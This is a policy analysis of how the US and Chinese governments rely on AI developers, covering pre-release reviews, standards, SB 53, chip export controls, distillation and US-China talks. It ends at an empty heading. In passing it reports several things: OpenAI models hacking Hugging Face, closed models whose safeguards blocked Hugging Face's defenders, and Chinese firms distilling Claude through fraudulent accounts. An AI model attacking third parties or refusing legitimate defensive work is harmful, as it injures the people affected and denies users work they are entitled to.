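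The process is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using this section to require a license or approval before release. Companies seem to have influenced the terms. Earlier drafts set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the law firm Pillsbury notes reports that the White House edited the order in response to industry concerns.

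The administration soon asked for more than the order provides for. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The agencies had not yet finished designing the voluntary process.

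OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, according to The Information. That suggests he thought refusing would delay the release longer. The administration had also recently shown that it could restrict access to a model when it briefly cut off foreigners, including some of the people who built it, from Anthropic's Mythos.

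In August, officials called in executives from the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and told them that the government would review new models, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Reviewers would check whether a model could help make biological weapons, break into classified systems or reach the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review would cover much more than the cyber benchmark in the June order, and the wording "would review" sounds less voluntary.

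VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has since rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain what legal power the officials used. If they relied on informal pressure, a developer would find the decision hard to challenge. Anthropic could sue over its supply-chain designation because Hegseth had issued it under two specific laws, but a court may have nothing to review if an official only makes a phone call.

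### The request to pause cryptography research

The cryptography dispute of December 2026 shows how much the government can depend on the companies it is trying to restrain. Much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages is safe only because certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

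They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. VandeHei reports that Google had also made some progress. He writes that none of the three has broken encryption, but that they believe they plausibly could with enough compute.

On December 3, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. He also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says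 it is unclear whether every company agreed. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputed these accounts on December 8 and said it was not slowing AI.

In their statement, the companies neither mention the request nor announce a pause. They argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that early warning gives defenders time to act. This reads like a polite refusal to stop the research altogether. But the companies did address the fear of theft by restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their strongest models and keeping their methods unpublished.

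Both sides have a reasonable case. If Chinese developers are only months behind, they may find the same weaknesses on their own, and a pause would leave defenders with less warning. But research that produces a working attack creates something worth stealing, and Anthropic has said it needs to protect its weights better. The government also responded publicly. On December 2 the NSA urged organizations to move to post-quantum encryption immediately, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

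Outsiders cannot yet tell what would have happened if a company had refused outright. Refusal apparently carried no legal penalty, but both companies needed the government's goodwill for their next releases.

### Technical standards

Laws tend to contain phrases such as "adequate testing", which technical standards define. A standard might specify how many questions a tester must ask a model and what share of the answers must be acceptable. Companies contribute engineers, test results and draft text, giving governments detail that their own staff could not easily write. A company that stays away is not punished, but it may later have to follow a method that suits a competitor.

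In the United States, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after taking contributions from more than 240 organizations. The framework is voluntary, although agencies and customers can require it in contracts.

Chinese standards bodies are closer to the regulators. A national committee, TC260, writes cybersecurity standards under the supervision of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its members include companies, universities and state institutes. In December 2024 the industry ministry set up a separate 41-member committee for AI standards, which also includes people from technology companies.

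TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services are unusually exact. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When testers draw 1,000 of them at random, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The last rule protects developers and users from a model that avoids unacceptable answers by refusing everything. Most of the test categories concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights rather than threats such as cyberattacks.

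China covers more of the severe risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 first published in September 2024. State cybersecurity specialists drafted the second version with research institutes and companies. It came out in September 2025 and added material on loss of human control and on the spread of risks through open models. Framework 3.0 followed in September 2026. These frameworks are guidance and carry no penalties of their own, but they matter because the committee can follow them with standards that turn a general concern into a test regulators expect developers to pass.

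### Procurement conditions

A government can also set rules as a customer, by requiring companies to supply products on its terms. It then gets the behavior it wants without regulating anyone else. In July 2025, for example, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Such conditions can also affect the public, because a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for everybody than a separate version for the government.

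A company that refuses a government's contract terms usually loses only the contract. But when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, Hegseth responded with a supply-chain designation. The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic may help explain the harshness. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was then the only company providing the Pentagon with AI for classified systems. The Pentagon could not simply have switched to one of its other suppliers on those networks.

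### California's SB 53 and federal law

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier models, so California's SB 53 is the main American example. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it that summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic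 risks. Large developers that break the rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 legally requires a company to follow its own framework, but lets the company decide what the framework says. California can penalize a developer for ignoring its framework, but not simply for setting a high threshold in it. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company that earns more than $500 million a year.

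Companies helped produce this result. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, after OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and made it easier to hold developers liable for catastrophic harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mostly required what the company and its main American competitors were already doing.

State AI laws may not last. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes how Trump directed federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI rules. The White House sent Congress legislative recommendations in March 2026. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury.

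Several developers now want Congress to act. By July 2026, Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but differed on how much power Washington should have.

Amodei and Altman went further on November 30. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared limits on how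 far AI may surpass people, and said developers should prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

### Filing and ethics review in China

China already requires something close to a license for public chatbots. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. The company typically submits its own safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials then test the service. By the end of 2024, the internet regulator had registered 302 services.

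The company gives the state detailed information about its product and does much of the testing itself. The state gets a record of who offers what and a chance to demand changes. A company that refuses cannot legally launch its service to the Chinese public.

Chinese companies can influence these rules before they take effect. The regulator's draft of April 2023 would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if users reported prohibited output. After comments from companies and academics, the final text required developers only to take effective measures to improve the data, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted systems not open to the public.

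The exemption leaves a gap in the rules' coverage of frontier risks. The rules apply to services for the public in China, so they may not cover a developer that only publishes model weights or a company that uses a powerful model internally, two of the cases that worry safety researchers most.

Ethics review applies earlier, at the research stage. Since December 2023, China has required organizations working on ethically sensitive AI to have an ethics committee of at least seven people, including someone from outside the organization. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger health or safety, also need a second review by outside experts. In August 2025, the industry ministry published draft rules specifically for AI. The committees get most of their information from the company's own staff, a weakness they share with American developers' internal safety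 groups.

The AI law that Beijing has announced would cover the technology's full life cycle, so it could bring development, release and use under one statute. The State Council had listed an AI law in its 2023 and 2024 plans but had not submitted a draft. The delay fits the government's general preference for narrow rules that it can revise quickly, and it gives companies more time to influence the text.

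### AI companies at the Security Council

Companies have also taken their proposals to the United Nations. On September 23, 2026, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a high-level meeting on AI. The invited speakers were the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). All three executives lead American companies. No Chinese developer was among the invited speakers, though China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke for his government.

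*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed proceeding in stages. Countries would start with small agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and finally create a global alert system. This order makes sense because a narrow ban is easier to agree on than inspections and gives countries something specific to verify. But the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits most of what such a ban would cover, so the difficult negotiations would begin with verification.

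Altman put more weight on speed. He asked for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and for secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, without which countries would report different things. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also called for governments to license frontier AI.

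Delangue saw a greater danger in a few companies and countries controlling AI than in powerful AI itself. During the summer, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. Delangue told the council that when his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. His account shows that a rule meant to stop attackers can also stop a defender who is not on the approved list. Attackers can use open models too, however, so this one case doesn't establish that such models make everyone safer.

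Governments disagreed about what to do with the companies' advice. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that the world could not leave the problem to them, and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any "new global governance structure", according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Russia's representative argued that each state should decide its own controls and that only governments should take part in any dialogue, which would leave companies with no formal role.

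### Whether large companies write rules only they can afford

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry steers regulation to serve itself. Critics of Amodei and Altman argue that extensive rules would protect the leading companies from competition. An audit or a security team costs a large developer and a small one roughly the same amount, so the small one spends a larger share of its budget on it. If the largest companies also supply most of the experts who write the rules, they can present their own practices as the minimum standard.

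David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Roytburg makes a similar point about the testing and verification that OpenAI and Anthropic proposed at the UN, since only a few well-funded developers could easily meet such requirements. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

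Open-model developers also object that a rule requiring them to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would in effect ban open weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open models prevent a few companies from concentrating power and are safer because more people can examine them. Roytburg cites an interview Zuckerberg gave during the week of the UN meeting as a sign that American technology companies were not united behind Amodei and Altman. Pakistan's delegation told the council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", a concern that many countries without frontier developers probably share.

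Zuckerberg and Delangue have commercial interests too. Meta has used open models to weaken competitors that charge for access, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. None of the three men, including Amodei, is wrong just because his argument benefits him.

The cost objection is weaker against rules with a high compute threshold. A training run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 70 million hours on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that can pay for this can afford to write a safety framework. The objection is stronger against a license for every developer, or against a fixed threshold that more companies will cross as chips get cheaper.

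So far, companies seem to have done more to weaken rules than to raise barriers against newcomers. The early-access period in Trump's order shrank from 90 days to 30, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and China's regulator softened its draft on chatbots. Companies had objected to the stricter version in each case, as had others. These examples suggest that the more common danger is rules too loose to restrain the large companies. Amodei's November plan would be an exception if Congress adopted it, but it would also let officials block Anthropic's own training and releases.

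Developers reply that they must be involved because only they have the technical knowledge. The cryptography case supports them, since the government learned about the weaknesses from the companies. So does the fact that outside testers often get a model after its developer has studied it for months. But governments are catching up. VandeHei considers the NSA capable of testing the best models itself, as Britain's AISI already does.

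Knowing how a model works does not give a company the right to decide how much risk the public should accept. Engineers at OpenAI can estimate how much a model would help someone attack a power grid, but whether that is reason enough to keep the model off the market depends on what other people would gain and lose. A regulator can ask developers for that estimate without giving them a vote on whether to allow the model's release. Chemical companies similarly advised on inspections of their plants while governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention.

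### Ways to limit company influence

Several designs would let governments use the companies' knowledge while making capture harder. Each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Design | What it would fix | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testers with a legal right of access | Officials no longer rely on a developer's account of its own model | Few people have the skills, and a tester that a developer pays may want to be hired again |
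| Evaluators inside the companies | Outsiders can see models that only staff use | Evaluators may grow close to the people they watch |
| Published minutes and drafts | The public can see who asked for which change | Officials cannot publish details of an unrepaired weakness |
| Paid seats for smaller firms and civil society | Large companies are no longer the only ones with time to take part | Newcomers may lack access to confidential evidence |
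| Duties that grow with a developer's size | Small developers avoid most of the cost | A small developer could still build a dangerous model |

The European Union combined these methods when it wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts led the drafting, and around 1,000 people and organizations could comment on successive drafts before the final version came out in July 2025. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl still complained that large developers had better access because they had separate workshops with the drafters. Including small firms has little effect if the important discussions happen without them.

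Independent testing would probably help most, because it reduces the dependence that gives companies their influence. It works best when a public body pays the testers and the law guarantees their access. CAISI's agreements meet only the first condition, because a developer can decline to sign. DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia AI, in which DeepSeek paid but could not change the findings, is a reasonable second choice where no public tester has access.

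Publishing minutes takes relatively little work, and the Defense Innovation Board showed that even a military advisory body can do part of its work in public. Chinese standards usually list the organizations that drafted them, so readers can see which companies took part but not what each one asked for. The public learns even less about the American reviews of unreleased models. Officials have good reasons to keep the details of a model's hacking abilities secret, but they could still publish, after a delay, how many models they reviewed, how many they held back and under what authority.

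## Control of chips and model access

Governments write most limits on access to chips and models, but the companies that sell these products apply the limits because they deal with the customers.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls. BIS lists products and specifies which destinations, buyers and uses require a license. A seller must check its product against the list, identify the buyer and its intended use, apply for a license if necessary, and keep records for five years. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. However, many of the rules on use apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of that use, which includes being aware that it is highly probable. A buyer who wants to evade these rules will lie to the seller about how it plans to use the product.

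BIS defines controlled AI chips largely by speed. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Companies can design chips that fall just outside a threshold. After the first controls in October 2022, Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips, for Chinese customers. BIS restricted the H800 in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

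### How an order for H200 chips proceeds

The H200, one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under license. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse such sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, while that of the B200, a Blackwell chip, is about 36,000.

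Suppose a Chinese internet company orders 10,000 H200s. Nvidia first asks how the company will secure the building and screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, and confirm that no military or military-intelligence user will get access. If the buyer rents out computing power, it must also agree not to pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.

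Nvidia must then show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. The total computing power of the H200s it exports to China cannot exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant the license.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, but the case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia therefore has to bring them to America, where the government collects a 25% tariff and an independent laboratory tests a sample to check that the chips are no faster than the application says. The laboratory does not check how the buyer later uses the chips, and BIS can inspect their use in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation.

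The order also needs Beijing's approval, which was the main obstacle in 2026. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though Washington had licensed more buyers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 chips each, but about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

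An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so that stock would have more than seven times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. Chinese companies need the computing power, but their government wants them to depend less on American chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

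Smugglers avoid the licensing process, typically by buying through a company in a country with looser rules and sending the servers on to China. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described a network that had relabeled Nvidia chips with the name of a fictitious company and had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

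Huang said that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted its technology. The company is investigating whether one customer, Singapore-based Megaspeed, smuggled chips, but has found no proof, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating. Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. When a customer does this, a seller can refuse further orders but cannot search the customer's buildings.

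### How the rules apply to a rented data center

A Chinese developer can also rent chips in another country. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent Blackwell chips to a Chinese developer that could not legally import them.

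Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) traces this opening to May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that chips for any company headquartered in China still needed a license, wherever the company used them, and said this had been the rule since 2023.

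A new rule on remote access to chips took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, about 760 H200s or 330 B200s.

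A supplier would now need a license to sell 2,000 B200s to a Malaysian operator that plans to rent half of them to a developer in Beijing. If the operator instead promises to serve only Malaysian customers and later rents to the developer, that change of use also requires a license. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

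The threshold is low enough that a developer could not train a frontier model at a single site below it. A run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's SB 53 applies, would take more than ten years on 760 H200s. But a developer could rent 700 chips from each of several operators. The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centers that share work as a single system, though separate operators might not know about one another. Scattered chips are poorly suited to a single large training run, which needs fast connections, but they work well enough for answering customers' questions or running small experiments. A developer could also rent through a company that conceals its Chinese parent.

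BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around limits on shipments. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Morrison Foerster thinks some of its claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details could change.

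### The rules in December 2026 and the bills before Congress

| Product or service | US position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell chips for a buyer in China | License required, with a presumption of denial |
| H200s exported from the United States to a buyer in China | Case-by-case review; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| H200s or Blackwell chips for a Chinese company's site abroad | License required, with a presumption of denial |
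| Chips for a foreign data center that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | License required since November 19 |
| Published model weights | No license required |

Congress is close to writing stricter rules into law. In July, House leaders added three chip measures to the annual defense bill, and the full House passed its version of the bill by mid-October. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the measures (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

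The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. BIS already presumes that it will refuse Blackwell sales, so the act would mainly stop the president from permitting them by changing policy, as Trump did for the H200. The act also covers remote access. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their controls.

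In July, Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and its American competitor AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the measures, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia has since changed its approach, announcing on November 30 that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for government audits. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting an earlier bill of his and now claimed to support the new one.

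### Nvidia's case for selling and the case for denial

Huang argues that if Nvidia leaves the Chinese market, Huawei will take it. Chinese developers would then write their software for Huawei's chips, and Huawei could use the revenue to design better ones and eventually sell them abroad. In April he said that conceding the market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia also has a financial interest in selling, though a smaller one than before. The $2.4 billion it earned from licensed sales in its latest quarter is less than 4% of its revenue for the quarter that ended in January.

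People who favor denying chips to China argue that the country's greatest shortage is computing power, and that every chip sold helps its developers train models that its armed forces can also use. The license conditions ban military users, but a company can train a model on licensed H200s and publish the weights, which the PLA can then download.

Nvidia's chips would currently add to China's supply more than they would replace Huawei's. Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and probably cannot fill the gap that Nvidia leaves, so withholding Nvidia's chips reduces the total available to Chinese developers in the near term. Huang's argument is stronger over the longer term, because guaranteed demand gives Huawei and its suppliers a reason to expand.

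But Beijing has weakened his argument by blocking most H200 imports. If China's government is determined to end its dependence on Nvidia, American permission to sell will not preserve that dependence for long. Nvidia seems to have adjusted and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. In November its board created a committee on national security and export controls, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

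### Whether controls slow Chinese developers

Chinese developers say that export controls on chips hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

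In November 2026, the Business Times reported a more specific estimate from unnamed sources, who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. A delay of around six months would be large compared with the current Chinese lag of three to seven months. But this is a forecast, and Moonshot has a reason to emphasize the harm. It might also find other chips.

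The main evidence on the other side is that Chinese developers are only months behind after four years of controls. They have partly compensated by using their chips more efficiently. But the controls were never tight during those years, because developers could buy H800s, rent chips abroad or obtain smuggled ones. Leaky controls did not stop China from staying close, but this is weaker evidence of what strict ones would do. The remote-access rule should provide a better test in 2027, if BIS enforces it and Beijing keeps blocking H200s.

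### Distillation of American models

A developer can also make up for a shortage of chips by learning from a competitor's model. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a rival's model usually breaks the rival's terms of service. Distillation does not reproduce the rival's weights, and the developer still needs a good model of its own to start with.

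American developers have tried to keep Chinese customers out. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms from using its services, wherever they operate. Those who distill American models get around such limits by using resellers and false accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed evidence of Chinese companies' unauthorized use of American models. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, account details and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also said that when it released a new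 Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways to hide where their requests came from, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract Gemini's reasoning.

If Anthropic's numbers are right, distillation could have mattered a great deal for MiniMax and Moonshot, and less for DeepSeek. DeepSeek has reported that one important stage in training R1 used about 800,000 examples. MiniMax's alleged exchanges would be 16 times that number, and DeepSeek's less than a fifth of it. But outsiders cannot check the accusations because Anthropic, which has long argued for tighter controls on China, has not released the underlying logs. The numbers also don't show how much of the text the companies used or how much their models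 improved.

In NSTM-4, a White House memorandum dated April 23, Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He accepted that distillation has legitimate uses. He promised that the government would share information with developers, help them coordinate their defenses, and explore ways to hold the foreign entities accountable. The memorandum did not create a ban or a penalty, so companies still have to detect the proxy accounts themselves.

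The Chinese government called the accusations groundless and an attack on the country's AI industry. DeepSeek's researchers gave a more technical reply in a *Nature* paper in September 2025. They wrote that they had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers those models had written. This is plausible because such text is common online, but it does not address Anthropic's later accusation about Claude. Chinese commentators also point out that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

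### Access to Anthropic's strongest models

Anthropic's own access limit on Claude Mythos Preview had kept out a Chinese think tank, among others.

On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed a stricter limit, an export order that cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, which it had put on general sale three days before the order. Online providers can usually tell which country a customer is in but rarely know the customer's citizenship, so withdrawing the model may have been the only quick way to comply.

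The government later lifted the order for Fable but not for Mythos. Officials were apparently willing to let foreigners use a very capable model as long as Fable's added safeguards worked.

The order showed how much faster a government can restrict a closed model than a chip. Anthropic could withdraw Fable and later restore it from its own servers, but Nvidia cannot recall an H200 from Shanghai. The published export rules, however, gave developers little warning of such an order. BIS has traditionally held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server without downloading it does not receive an export, and the November rule removed the only control-list entry written specifically for AI model weights. If Washington continues to restrict models through individual orders, developers and their foreign customers will find it hard to plan.

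### China's draft controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

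The draft treats open-source technology more leniently. Anything already public through an open-source release or a paper is exempt, so Alibaba's published Qwen models could continue to circulate. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, which suggests that a developer might need some form of approval before first publishing a listed technology. Beijing could then block the release of a dangerous or strategically valuable model. The effect will depend on the final list and on how often officials refuse approval. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

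The two countries are therefore protecting different advantages. Washington mainly restricts chips, where its lead is largest. Beijing's draft would stop Chinese know-how from moving abroad and still let China keep the foreign customers that open models attract.

### Why published weights escape most access limits

Both governments exempt published models partly because they can do so little about them. Limiting access requires a company that can check customers and refuse to serve them, and nobody can do that once the weights are public. American rules generally exclude published software and technology for the same reason. Even the strictest control on model weights that the United States has proposed, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), applied only to closed weights.

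Chips still limit how widely people can use the largest open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2, published in 2025, has a trillion parameters and needs roughly eight Nvidia H200 chips to run at all. A company that wants to serve millions of people with such a model needs thousands of chips, which a government can restrict. A government can also regulate the cloud companies that host the model. These measures would do little against a military unit or a criminal group that needs only one or two servers. Chinese buyers can also increasingly use Huawei's chips instead.

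## What the two governments have agreed

Neither government can restrict what the other's companies build, so a limit that covers developers in both countries needs an agreement. By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials should keep talking about AI, and that each side should be able to warn the other about serious AI incidents. None of this is in a treaty. Most of it appears only in readouts, the summaries that each government publishes separately after a meeting, and the two versions often differ.

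### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met in California in November 2023. Officials met only once under Biden, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The United States had planned a technical meeting and sent technology specialists, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's envoy for emerging technology. China's delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, but its leader, Yang Tao, was a specialist in American relations who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

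The two governments issued no joint statement. In its readout, the White House reported that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that its side had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry and had called for the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance.

Biden and Xi went further at a summit in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, where they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published this in nearly identical words, which makes it the clearest AI agreement the two countries have reached.

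The statement is also narrow. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the systems that inform that decision. Either country could let AI analyze satellite data for signs of a missile launch, and if the AI raised a false alarm, a president with ten minutes to respond would still be making a human decision. The statement also provides no way to verify compliance. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing to it, because US policy had required a human in the loop for nuclear use since 2022 and China was not known to be planning anything different.

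### The Beijing summit of May 2026

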